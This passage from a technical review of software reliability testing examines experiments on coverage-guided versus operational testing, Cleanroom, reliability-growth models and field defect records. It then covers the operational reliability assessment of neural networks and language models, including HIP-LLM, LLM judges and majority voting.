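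For example, three functions might account for 60%, 30% and 10% of use, and fail 10%, 0% and 20% of their first tests. The values of *c* are then 0.75, 0 and 0.25, and the next round gives the functions about 28%, 43% and 28% of the tests, so the most used function loses more than half its share. The rule assumes that engineers fix the failures already found, so it moves tests to places where failures have not yet appeared.

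Within a function, covrel ranks the unused tests by the code they run. It divides the program's code into three groups by how often earlier tests ran it, and gives the least-used group ten times the weight of the middle group and a hundred times the weight of the most-used group. It then runs the highest-ranked tests. Because this selection is almost deterministic, importance weighting cannot recover θ from the results, so measuring the outcome requires a separate operational test.

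The experiment used 18 versions of four C programs: Grep, Gzip, Sed and Flex. Each version had about 4,600 to 14,500 lines of code and a pool of 214 to 809 tests. The faults came from a public research repository, whose contributors had planted them. Each scenario combined one program version, one coverage criterion and either all the detectable faults or only the "hard" ones. The experimenters divided each program's tests among three to six functions and generated 50 random operational profiles for each scenario, treating all tests of the same function as equally likely in use.

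Covrel usually needed fewer tests than operational testing to find every detectable fault. It won more often than it lost in 77 of 96 scenarios (80%). It did less well when the experimenters compared reliability partway through, at 10%, 50% and 90% of the tests that the faster method needed to find all of these faults.

| Stage of testing | Profiles where covrel was ahead | Profiles where operational testing was ahead | Ties |
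|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| 50% | 17.1 | 11.9 | 21.0 |
| 90% | 16.3 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| First to find every detectable fault | 34.6 | 13.8 | 1.6 |

(The figures are averages per scenario, out of 50 profiles.)

Of the three intermediate stages, only the halfway point showed a statistically significant difference. The large advantage at the end is in the time taken to find the last fault, and a tester doesn't know when that has happened. This advantage also has little to do with the operational profile, because once a method has removed every fault, it makes no difference how often users would have met each one.

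In seven of the 18 versions, one method won more often at the 90% stage but the other more often found the last fault first, though in two of the seven the 90% result was nearly even. For the third version of Flex, covrel had the higher reliability at that stage in an average of 20 of the 50 profiles and the lower in fewer than one, yet operational testing found the last fault first in about 43. For the third version of Grep, covrel was behind at all three stages but found the last fault first in about 35 profiles. The 1998 model predicts such reversals.

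The reported significance of the final result, about three in a billion, is too strong. The calculation treats the 96 scenarios as separate observations, but up to six of them share one version of a program and its pool of tests. Covrel lost overall on four of the 18 versions, usually under every criterion. Bertolino and colleagues suspect that it is poorly suited to some types of failure region. The win counts also omit the size of the difference, so a win could mean a large fall in θ or a trivial one.

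Covrel was also compared with two rules that use coverage alone. One always picks the test that covers the most code. Covrel beat it in 46 of 54 comparisons, including 12 where the coverage rule never found all the detectable faults. The other picks the test that adds the most code not yet covered. It lost to covrel in half of the 54 comparisons and failed to find all the faults in 22. If those 22 failures are included in its losses, as they were for the first rule, it needed no more tests than covrel in 27 of the 32 comparisons where it found them all. So coverage alone was often fast but unreliable, much like a debug method with a high detection rate for most regions and a rate of zero for a few.

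In *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation using Coverage Spectrum*, Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues later extended the approach from choosing existing tests to generating new ones.

### Teams that did not run their own code

*Cleanroom Software Development: An Empirical Evaluation* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1987) reports an experiment that included the people who write and repair programs, whom simulated campaigns leave out. Fifteen three-person teams developed the same system, and their versions ranged from 800 to 2,300 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom, in which developers check their code by reasoning about it instead of running it, and independent testers then run statistical tests. The other five teams used a more traditional approach.

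The Cleanroom teams' products met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of tests generated from operational use. Six of the ten teams delivered at least 91% of the required functions. Most of the developers said they would use the method again, although 86% missed the satisfaction of running their programs to some extent.

The experiment is better evidence about Cleanroom than about operational testing, because Cleanroom also changes how developers specify, design and check their code, and any of those changes could explain the result. To isolate the effect of testing, the experimenters would have had to give the same untested programs to debug testers and operational testers. The two advantages may also partly overlap, since a missing function would presumably fail its operational tests too. The experiment does count against the belief that developers must debug their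 own code to produce a working program, at least for small programs.

### How far growth models overestimate reliability

Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001), in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, studied the accuracy of reliability estimates instead of the quality of the repaired program. They used two reliability-growth models. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

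m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where *a* is the number of failures that testing would eventually produce and *b* determines how quickly they appear. The Musa-Okumoto model uses a logarithm instead:

m(t) = c ln(1 + t/s),

where *c* and *s* set the scale of the curve. In both, the chance of no failure during a further period *x* is e^(−[m(t + x) − m(t)]). The Goel-Okumoto curve levels off, so a long quiet period implies that almost no failures are left. The Musa-Okumoto curve keeps rising ever more slowly and is therefore usually less optimistic.

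Chen, Lyu and Wong attribute overestimates of reliability to saturation. Every testing technique eventually stops finding faults, even if the program still has some. The intervals between failures then lengthen, which raises the models' reliability estimates even if the program has not improved. Their correction reduces the time credited to any test that neither causes a failure nor runs code that earlier tests missed. This shortens the measured intervals between failures and lowers the estimated reliability.

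The experiments used three programs and compared the reliability estimates with reliability measured by running each program on further inputs from the same profile. The first was a simulated program with 1,000 nodes and artificial faults. The second, autopilot, lands airliners and consists of five independently developed versions with 7,000 lines in total and 30 natural faults. The third, orecolo, was written for the European Space Agency and lets users describe arrays of antennas. It has about 10,000 lines and had 33 natural faults. Inputs for the first two programs followed a uniform profile, and those for orecolo came from a predefined operational profile.

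| Program | Largest overestimate, Goel-Okumoto | Largest overestimate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated program | 34% | 3% |
| Autopilot | 100% | 84% |
| Orecolo | 12% | 2% |

The correction worked well on the simulated program and on orecolo, but hardly at all on autopilot. At the worst point for autopilot, the true reliability was 0.45, and the correction lowered the model's estimate only from 0.90 to 0.83. It lowered the Musa-Okumoto estimate from 0.81 to 0.74, still far too high. Chen, Lyu and Wong conclude that the technique properly corrects overestimation in the cases they studied, which overstates the result for autopilot. They attribute the smaller improvement there to the very few faults left at that late stage, but those faults made the program fail in more than half of its runs.

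The autopilot testing was also short, with the last measurement taken after 8,025 seconds, or about 30 flights of the maximum length. When a test failed, the testers fixed the fault and repeated the test until the program passed, so successive runs were not independent draws from an operational profile.

A small percentage error in estimated reliability can mean a large error in estimated failure probability. At the end of testing on orecolo, after 599 tests, the Goel-Okumoto model overestimated reliability by 3.1%, or 2.1% after correction. If the true reliability was 0.96, the estimates were about 0.99 and 0.98. The true failure probability was then 0.04, compared with estimates of about 0.01 and 0.02, so a user would have met failures about four times as often as the uncorrected estimate implied and twice as often as the corrected one implied.

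The correction also has a more basic problem. If tests are independent draws from the operational profile, a clean test that covers no new code provides as much evidence about θ as any other clean test. Discounting it makes sense when the test profile differs from actual use. Chen, Lyu and Wong give that difference as a reason for their method, but their experiments use the same profile for testing and measurement. The overestimates must therefore have another cause, probably the shape of the models' curves or the repeated tests. The correction may still be a practical remedy for those problems, but two successes and one near-failure are little evidence for it.

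In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) tested a system whose faults they knew in advance. They could therefore compare the estimates of several reliability-growth models with the system's true reliability under different operational profiles. Errors in the profile did not greatly reduce the models' accuracy, though the effect depended on how thoroughly the system had been tested.

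This is encouraging, but it comes from one system and doesn't contradict the worst-case bound. After thorough testing, the remaining failure regions may be small under any plausible profile, in which case a mistake in the profile does little harm. However, Chen, Lyu and Wong also observe that the models' estimates are somewhat insensitive to changes in the profile, while actual reliability is sensitive to them. An estimate may therefore be wrong after users change what they do, even if it stays the same.

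### Does spreading tests out assess reliability better?

*Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2013) claims that adaptive random testing both finds failures faster and improves reliability estimation. The method relies on the observation that failing inputs often lie close together. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be some distance away. In the version studied, each new test is whichever of ten random inputs is farthest from its nearest earlier test.

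They compared this method with ordinary random testing on ten UNIX utilities of 90 to 842 lines. The inputs were lists of randomly generated arguments, and the distance between two inputs depended on how many categories of the specification they differed in. For sets of one to 1,000 tests, they measured four kinds of code coverage and the mutation score, which is the share of small artificial changes to the program that the tests detect.

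Spreading the tests gave higher coverage and mutation scores when there were few tests, with a slight exception for one measure on one program. The two methods became about equal as the number of tests approached what a reliability claim requires. Even 1,000 tests without a failure show only that θ is below about 0.003.

None of these measurements is a failure probability. The experiment had no operational profile, and nobody estimated θ or compared an estimate with the true value. Chen, Kuo and colleagues reason that higher coverage improves reliability estimation, and they cite the 2001 work on growth models. But that work used coverage to discount some tests in a calculation, and did not show that tests with higher coverage produce better estimates.

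The mutation scores are also less relevant to reliability than they seem, because they leave out many of the rare failures that would matter in a highly reliable program. Some artificial changes don't alter a program's behaviour, so no test can detect them. To remove these, the experimenters ran 100,000 random tests and excluded every change that none of the tests detected, which was 2,755 of 3,954 usable changes, or 70%. Some of the excluded changes may have altered the program's behaviour on rare inputs. A change that causes a failure once in 100,000 random tests on average has a 37% chance of going undetected in that many tests.

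Spreading can bias an estimate even if every candidate comes from the operational profile. Suppose 99% of demands are of kind A and 1% are of kind B, demands of the same kind are at distance zero from each other, and the first test was an A. The next test will be a B if any of the ten candidates is a B, which happens with probability 9.6%. If only B demands fail, the second test is almost ten times as likely to fail as a demand in use. With two kinds, the bias ends once a B test has run, but it could last much longer in a program with many rare kinds.

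The claim has some merit because, as with stress tests, a run without failures would be strong evidence of reliability if testers knew that the tests were at least as likely as normal use to hit each failure region. Higher coverage makes this more plausible for some regions but doesn't prove it for any. The method detects the first failure faster, which is a reason to use it for debugging but not for estimating reliability.

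### Small pools, planted faults and invented profiles

The pools of tests in the covrel experiment were too small to contain the rare failures that make high reliability difficult to achieve. If all 809 tests of Grep were equally likely in use, a region that only one of them exposed would have a failure rate of about 0.0012. For Gzip, with 214 tests, the rate would be about 0.005. Regions with failure rates of one in a million, like those in the 1998 examples, could not occur under such profiles. The pools came from a systematic method that divides a specification into categories, so even the "operational" tests were debug tests drawn in different proportions.

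The planted faults may also have differed from those that survive ordinary debugging. To count as "hard", a fault only had to be exposed by fewer than half of the tests. Of the 206 planted faults, 93 could not be detected by any test in the pools, and a program could reach a measured reliability of 1 with all of its undetectable faults still in place. Bertolino and colleagues acknowledge that users might encounter those faults. Natural faults avoid part of this problem, but they are scarce, and the experiments with autopilot and orecolo each cover only one set of mistakes.

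The invented profiles also seldom included rarely used functions. The experimenters drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each function and divided each number by the total. With this method, a given function receives less than 1% of use in only about 1 in 100 profiles if the program has three functions, and about 1 in 40 if it has six. But much of the theoretical argument about equal coverage concerns functions that users seldom run. Bertolino and colleagues say further experiments with true profiles may be needed.

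The 18 versions tested come from only four programs. Some versions differ greatly, and the fifth version of Sed changed nearly every major function, but all four programs are command-line tools that process files or text. Experiments on them therefore provide little evidence about aircraft controls or banking systems.

The largest omission from these experiments is the human debug tester. A coverage rule mechanically selects tests from a pool, while an experienced tester looks for the mistakes that a particular programmer is likely to make. None of these experiments measured that tester's detection rate for regions of different sizes, although the comparison with operational testing depends on it. The simulations also repair every exposed fault perfectly and at no cost. To measure how well such testers do, researchers would need to record which failures the testers find before release and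 how often users encounter the ones they missed.

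## Records of software in use

Records of failures after release supply half of that comparison, since they show how often users encounter faults the testers missed. Both the faults and the operational profile are real. But nobody controls the conditions, and a company that changes how it tests usually changes other things at the same time.

### Defects that surface once in 5,000 years

The best-known records come from Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. Adams wanted to know when customers should install a fix before the defect affects them and when they should wait until it does. The answer depends on how many failures the defect would otherwise cause. Developers normally issue a fix for each defect they learn of, so a defect here is roughly a failure region.

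In Adams's model, each defect causes failures at random during running time, at its own rate, and these rates form a distribution. According to Zhao, about a third of the observed defects belonged to a class that averaged roughly 5,000 years between failures.

Failure intervals as long as 5,000 years are estimated by combining the running time of many machines. If 10,000 copies of a program each run for a year, a defect that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average will cause about two failures among them. That is too few to measure the rate of any single defect. One failure in 5,000 machine-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average interval between about 900 and 200,000 years. A distribution fitted to many defects uses much more data, so the 5,000-year figure is better read as a description of a class of defects than as a measurement of each one.

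A defect that surfaces once every 5,000 years of running adds 0.0002 failures per year. Removing 100 such defects lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing one defect that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. Zhao offers this calculation only as an illustration, but it can easily be extended to show what a user would notice. Suppose a program contains exactly these 101 defects and runs all year.

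| Defects removed | Failures per year | Chance of a year without failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 80% |
| The 100 that surface every 5,000 years | 0.20 | 82% |
| The one that surfaces every five years | 0.02 | 98% |

Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes early comes from a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which users discover early in the life of the code. Once the code has had hundreds of months of use, the typical user is better off waiting until a problem occurs before installing most fixes.

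One reason for waiting is that a fix can introduce a new defect. Removing a defect that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If one such fix in 1,000 introduced a defect that causes a failure every five years, the fixes would add as many failures on average as they prevented. If one in 100 did, they would add ten times as many as they prevented. The mathematical models omit this risk because they assume perfect repairs.

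The rare defects may still be worth removing for someone other than the individual user. A supplier with 10,000 installations would see about 200 failures a year from the 100 defects in the table, and would have to handle a support call for each. The consequences of failure also matter. If an aircraft had a single defect that caused a catastrophic failure once every 5,000 years, or about 44 million hours, the failure rate would be more than twenty times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

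Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams, along with earlier work at Boeing, as evidence that the contributions of different faults to unreliability can vary by several orders of magnitude. The model case in which debug testers repair many unimportant failures depends on a spread of that size, so this evidence makes it look less contrived. The case also depends on debug tests being poor at finding the large failure regions. Adams's data give no evidence of this because they contain failure rates but no detection rates.

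### Cleanroom outside the laboratory

In 1986, Currit, Dyer and Mills described how Cleanroom was used in industry. Cleanroom aims to shift effort from removing bugs to preventing them, so only the independent testers run the program. Littlewood and Strigini note that its advocates make very strong claims about how reliable the software is even before testing. This makes it hard to tell what the statistical testing contributed, as in the controlled experiment with teams.

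NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory compared three methods on its own projects, in a study that Littlewood and Strigini summarise. The traditional method had several phases of testing and ended with acceptance against a checklist of functions. The other two, Cleanroom and a "modified" method, used statistical testing for acceptance. The modified method also involved far less testing by developers than the traditional one.

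These two methods roughly halved the effort needed to test the software. Defect density at acceptance was about the same for Cleanroom as for the traditional method, and lower for the modified method. The people involved felt that testing with operational scenarios was much more effective than testing by developers.

Each method was used on only two projects, so even if both traditional projects had needed more testing effort than the other four, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 15. The defect densities are even harder to interpret because the acceptance tests differed. A checklist covers each function, while a statistical test mostly exercises the functions people use, so equal densities need not mean equal reliability. The study does suggest that these teams could give up a good deal of developer testing without obvious serious consequences.

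Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, attacked Cleanroom as leading to "false confidence". Frankl and colleagues quote him to show how deeply traditional testers object to it. They also present the opposing argument, that formal development methods, properly applied, prevent the failures that debug testing of individual units would normally expose, so the effort is better spent on random testing of the whole system. On this view, operational testing then finds each remaining failure with a probability proportional to its seriousness.

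The last step of this argument is true only if "serious" means "frequent". The first step also has a weakness, because an advocate can use the words "properly applied" to blame any bad result on the people who applied the method. Frankl and colleagues observe that case studies of formal development vary greatly in the care taken and in the results.

Whether Beizer's charge of false confidence is fair depends on what a Cleanroom team claims. If the team runs 300 tests drawn from a sound operational profile and sees no failures, it is justified in claiming with 95% confidence that the failure probability θ is below about 1%. The charge is fair if the team takes the same tests to show that the code is nearly free of defects, or if the profile is a guess.

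But measuring a program honestly doesn't improve it, and the critics have a reasonable point about this. A team that omits debug testing relies on its design and checking to keep out every failure region too small for operational tests to find. Industrial experience doesn't establish whether design and checking do so. Frankl and colleagues also consider attempts to link thorough debug testing with software quality preliminary at best, and conclude that neither side can really claim to have established its case.

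### Profile-based testing at AT&T

Musa's main example of success is AT&T's International Definity, a private branch exchange (a switching system for a company's internal telephones). One of his teaching slides, *Why SRE?* (1999), gives the results of applying software reliability engineering, which means managing a project by operational profiles and reliability targets. Customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long, total development time fell by 30%, and there were no serious service outages in two years of deployment. Littlewood and Strigini, who compare the release with the previous major one, add that maintenance costs fell to a tenth of their previous level, but they give the 30% as the reduction in the time needed to introduce a new product.

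These improvements are large, and most are in things a customer or manager would care about, but their cause is much less clear. *A software reliability engineering success story. AT&T's Definity PBX* (Jensen, 1995) describes several quality initiatives over five years, including incremental development, in which engineers build and test a product in stages. Incremental development, profile-based testing, or both could have shortened the test interval. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that Musa's team used statistical testing together with other quality techniques.

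There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. If the previous release was unusually poor, the next would probably have looked better whatever the team did. The number of reported problems depends on how many customers run a release and for how long, so a tenfold fall measures the change in reliability only if the two releases had similar use. Companies are also less likely to write up a project in which the new method made no difference.

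Musa reports that in Definity, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of use, and 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. He also reports that testing the most-used operations first made reliability improve significantly faster.

The first pair of figures shows how much the profile changes a test plan. A tester who treated all operations equally would give the busiest fifth 20% of the tests, whereas an operational tester gives them 90%, or 4.5 times as many. The other operations get an eighth of the tests they would get under equal treatment. Musa argued in 1993 that a profile is useful when a project has to stop testing early. This is because the operations people use most will have been tested most, whenever testing stops.

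The second pair implies that an average fault in the worst fifth caused 76 times as many failures as an average fault among the rest. This agrees with Adams's finding that a few defects matter far more than the others. The worst faults were not necessarily in the busiest operations. A rarely used operation that always fails can cause more failures than a frequently used one that fails once in 10,000 uses, and testing the most frequently used operations first would be a poor way to find its fault.

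A profile for a product like this has to be simplified somewhat, because customers install and use it in so many ways. In *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, Juhlin (1992) divided the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, so that a manageable set of test environments could represent the customers. The approach is sensible, but it gives little protection to customers whose configuration and usage resemble none of those environments.

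Developing the profile was the largest cost of applying the method to Definity, but that cost can be small compared with the whole project. On the biggest project Musa describes, with 1,000 developers and several large profiles, the work took one person full time. Analysing the results cost little by comparison. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, statistical testing of the reactor's protection software was an afterthought. Licensing already required an expensive test harness with a reactor simulator, so managing the tests statistically added no significant cost.

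Michael Lyu applied reliability models to five space applications at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and to a million-line telecommunications system at Bellcore. Littlewood and Strigini report that his results confirm that accurate predictions are possible in most circumstances, provided that the operational environment is captured as accurately as possible. His experience is evidence about measuring reliability more than about improving it. An analyst can check a predicted failure rate against the observed one without knowing why the software was good or bad, so other changes in a project affect this kind of evidence less than they affect claims about which method improved the software.

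### Which failures reach the record

A failure enters the record only if somebody notices it, reports it and persuades the developer that the software was to blame. *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems* reports that at Avaya, a telecommunications company, fewer than 1% of customer service requests end up as customer-found defects, partly because the development team does its own screening. Many of the other requests are presumably questions or installation problems rather than unrecorded failures. But the count is sensitive to the screening. If the share of requests accepted as defects fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, recorded defects would fall by a third even though the product had not changed.

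Avaya measures quality by the fraction of systems affected by a defect. If one customer out of 10,000 reports 50 defects, the fraction is 0.0001, but if 50 customers report one each, it is 0.005, even though the number of defects is the same. If a typical customer makes N demands in the period, the fraction roughly estimates 1 − R(N), the probability that a customer meets at least one failure. This holds only if customers report their failures, and the fraction leaves out any failures a customer meets after the first.

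Users probably report some kinds of failure less often than others, so reports can distort the relative failure rates of defects as well as the absolute ones. Users tend to notice when a telephone exchange stops working, but they may overlook a slightly wrong total on a bill for years. If users report only one in 100 of the failures that a defect causes, a defect that causes a failure every 50 years will appear to cause one every 5,000 years. Any distribution of failure rates based on reports, including Adams's, could therefore include some common failures that appear rare because users seldom report them.

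Records of use undercount the rarest defects, because most of them may never appear. A defect that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 machine-years has only an 18% chance of causing one in 1,000 machine-years of use. If 33 such defects have appeared by then, the program probably started with about 180. Rare defects therefore make up a smaller share of the observed defects than of all the defects in the program.

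Records of real use can correct mistakes that no laboratory experiment would reveal. Littlewood and Strigini recommend comparing the test profile with usage data after release, because forecasts of how people will use a system are often inaccurate. Users find purposes for new features that the developers did not foresee, and a new feature can change how often they use the old ones. If actual use differs greatly from the test profile, the reliability estimate may be wrong.

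Individual failures can also show what testing should have caught. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the synchronisation bug that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch would have caused a failure in more than one mission in 100. Three hundred realistic simulated missions would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it. The case is a good argument for doing some operational testing of critical software, but weak evidence about how often such testing would have helped, since people remember the bug because testing missed it.

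Ordinary field records are not enough to compare test methods, because users cannot report failure regions that were found and removed before release. A product with few frequent failures after release may have had excellent testers or programmers who made few serious mistakes. A developer could partly separate these explanations by keeping the version from before testing and running it on recorded customer inputs. If an oracle could judge the outputs, this would show how often users would have met each failure that was removed. The failures that remain in the repaired version would show what the testers had missed.

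## Tests of machine-learned models against their expected use

A machine-learned model's behaviour comes from fitting many parameters to examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Operational testing still applies to it, because the method needs only demands drawn from use and a way to judge the results. But several assumptions that were reasonable for conventional programs do not hold for machine-learned models.

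### Random outputs, rewordings and retraining

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input may succeed on one occasion and fail on the next. The indicator φ(x), which was either 0 or 1, becomes f(x), the chance that the model fails on input x:

θ = Σ Q(x)f(x).

This randomness makes little difference when a tester draws a new demand for every test and runs it once. Each test still fails with probability θ, so the binomial formulas still hold. The randomness matters more when a tester runs the same few inputs many times.

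An operational profile cannot practically list every sentence a user might type, so it lists requests by meaning and treats all wordings of a request as one demand. This grouping is harmless for a calculator that ignores spaces, but a language model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

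Zhao therefore adds a second distribution to the profile. If users make request r with probability Q(r) and express it as input x with probability K(x|r), then

θ = Σ Q(r) Σ K(x|r)f(x),

where the first sum runs over requests and the second over the ways of expressing each one. Zhao calls the chance of success on one request, averaged over K, its local probabilistic robustness. Suppose 70% of customers ask to cancel a subscription in words that the model always handles, and 30% use words on which it fails half the time. The failure probability for this request is 15%, but a tester who tries the first wording 1,000 times will see no failures.

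The 76-point difference shows that format can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how often users choose formats that the model handles badly. Artificial paraphrases don't show this either. A random sample of real messages does, because each message is in the words its user chose. Adding a separate allowance for rewording to the results from such a sample would count the same variation twice.

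Engineers often respond to failures in a machine-learned model by retraining it on corrected examples. In the theory, a fix removes one failure region and changes nothing else, but retraining adjusts parameters that can affect any output. The inputs that stop failing may not form a recognisable set, and other inputs may start to fail. A region's failure rate q and detection rate d then have no clear meaning, so engineers cannot use the formulas for delivered reliability to predict the result of a repair.

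Testers can measure the effect of retraining by running the old and new versions of a model on the same operational demands. Suppose that out of 1,000 demands, 20 that used to fail now succeed and 15 that used to succeed now fail. The estimated improvement is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new version may be no better. A tester who reran only the old failures would see the 20 repairs and none of the 15 new failures. Some of the 35 changes might also come from randomness in the model's output rather than from retraining.

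The judge is often another language model, which can miss failures and raise false alarms. If it catches a fraction c of the failures and wrongly rejects a fraction a of the good outputs, the observed failure rate is

o = cθ + a(1 − θ), which gives θ = (o − a)/(c − a).

With c = 0.8, a = 0.02 and an observed rate of 3%, θ is about 1.3%. If the false-alarm rate a is really 0.01, θ is about 2.5%, so an error of one percentage point in a can change the estimate by a factor of nearly two. Zhao suggests having experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and warns that several judges may agree because they share a bias, which comparing their verdicts cannot reveal.

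Testers must also decide whether declining to answer is a failure. Zhao cites Zhou and colleagues, who compared models from three families. Models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, some of which human checkers overlooked. Such a model might look better or worse than its predecessor depending on how the tester scores a refusal.

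### Early work on neural networks

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, applied the distinction between debug and operational testing to deep neural networks. At the time, most research on testing these networks looked for adversarial examples, inputs altered, often very slightly, so that the network gets them wrong. Li and colleagues considered this a form of debug testing and doubted its value, because developers expect a statistical model to make some mistakes, and a single mistake gives little help in correcting the network. Their argument is good when the aim is average accuracy, but weaker when one mistake can do serious harm.

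Finding the correct output for each test input can be expensive. A hospital that wants to use a network trained elsewhere can easily collect scans from its own patients, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may take a biopsy. The researchers therefore looked for a way to estimate accuracy from fewer labelled examples, using the principle behind stratified estimation. If testers can group inputs so that the network does about equally well on all the inputs in a group, a few labels from each group are enough.

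Grouping inputs by the network's confidence score worked very well when the network suited the new data but badly when it did not, which is when a hospital most needs the test. An alternative method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the stage just before its final prediction, and chooses a sample whose distribution of outputs resembles that of the full collection. In experiments with the networks LeNet, VGG and ResNet, this method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. If a network's true accuracy is 90%, simple random sampling needs 900 labels for a standard error of one percentage point, so the method would save about 450. The resulting estimate describes the collected scans and applies to future patients only if they resemble past ones.

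In 2021, Zhao, Huang and colleagues addressed debugging in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, which proposed an initial design for finding adversarial examples that are also fairly likely to occur in use. This would help testers avoid the "debugger's nightmare" of the 1998 models. In the same year, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo presented a sampling method for both finding a network's mistakes and estimating its accuracy.

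### HIP-LLM and the effect of the task mix

Later work on language models returned to the older definition of reliability, R(N), the chance of N independent demands in a row without a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition, counting each task as one demand. Its method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It estimates a success probability for each subdomain, then weights the estimates by each subdomain's share of use, as in stratified estimation.

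The method shares evidence between subdomains of the same domain. Suppose the assessor expects a success rate μ in the domain and gives that belief the weight of ν observations. After C successes in N tests, the estimate for a subdomain is

(C + μν)/(N + ν).

With μ = 0.85 and ν = 50, six successes in ten tests give an estimate of 0.81, but 600 in 1,000 give 0.61, because the prior belief has less influence as the number of tests grows. HIP-LLM estimates μ and ν from the results for all the subdomains in the domain, so strong results in one subdomain raise the estimates for the others.

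Assessors can seldom justify an exact prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a range for each of the prior's parameters and reports the resulting range of answers. These ranges can include priors that contradict the assessor's beliefs. In the paper's example, an assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 and describes this with a Beta distribution whose first parameter lies between 8 and 18 and whose second lies between 2 and 4. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, so it can be as low as 8/12, or 0.67, well below the expected range.

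The clearest result is that a model's failure probability depends on the operational profile. In the paper's accuracy table, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions for high-school pupils. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% respectively. For a mixture of the two kinds of question, the failure probability is the average of the two error rates, weighted by each kind's share of the mixture.

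| Share of BoolQ | Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o failures | Sonnet 4.5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 16.2% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 37.7% | 14.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o would have a 17% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure with an 80/20 mix, but under 1% with a 20/80 mix. The mix matters much less for Sonnet 4.5 because its two scores are close.

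Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of use from which to measure these mixes, so they chose weights for illustration and, in their main analysis, weighted each set of questions by its size. The number of questions in a benchmark depends on what its builders could collect and does not indicate what users ask.

The 55.2% may also be wrong. It puts GPT-4o far below the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which scored 82.0% on RACE-H, but the paper describes fitted curves that put GPT-4o ahead. Under the main weights, the table implies an overall success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o, while the paper reports between 80% and 87% for every model. The calculation shows how a profile can change reliability, but it should not be taken as a finding about GPT-4o.

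A simulation with a true success rate of 0.586 compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods, but it doesn't show which is the most accurate. With the smaller samples, all the estimates were within about 0.016 of the truth, whether or not the method had the correct profile, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. With the larger samples and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's reported medians range from 0.5784 to 0.5797, but its 90% interval begins at 0.5832. Under the paper's definitions, the interval must contain the medians, so at least one of these results is wrong.

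### Dependence between turns

HIP-LLM applies only to tasks that start in a fresh session. Within a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input to the next, so one early misunderstanding can make every later reply wrong. The earlier calculation, in which a model that fails on one response in 1,000 fails in one ten-response conversation in 100, assumed that failures are independent. If failing conversations instead fail on all ten responses, the same failure rate means that only one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure. A tester who knows only the rate per response cannot determine which figure is closer to the truth.

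Clustering also reduces the amount of evidence. Suppose a tester examines 200 conversations of ten responses each. If the correlation between failures in the same conversation is ρ, the 2,000 responses are worth

2,000/(1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2 that is about 714, and with ρ = 1 it is 200. The simplest remedy is to count a whole conversation as one demand, which is also closer to what a customer cares about. A tester then needs many more responses to reach the same number of demands.

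Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to test how much memory affects their estimates. They put 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session, and the retained text grew to about 201 kilobytes. They then recalculated reliability with the BoolQ success rate set at 91.5% for independent tasks and at 94.0% and 94.5% for increasing dependence. The estimates shifted smoothly, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the recalculation changes the average success rate while still treating the outcomes as independent, so it doesn't test the main danger, that dependent results make an interval too narrow.

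### Several models and nine substances

Developers sometimes have several models answer the same question and take a vote. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extended HIP-LLM to such systems. If two or more of three models fail with probability Φ, and the program that counts the votes fails with probability v, the system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v)Φ.

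It can never be lower than v, however good the models are. This counts the vote as failed whenever any two models are wrong, which is slightly pessimistic because models that omit different items can still be outvoted on each item.

The test used a program that reads web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extracts the official hazard statements for a substance. An answer was correct only if it listed exactly the right statements. Each of three models read the pages for nine substances ten times, and three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons. No model failed on the two substances with a single statement. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three models failed in 1 of 70, which was much better than Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone but no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

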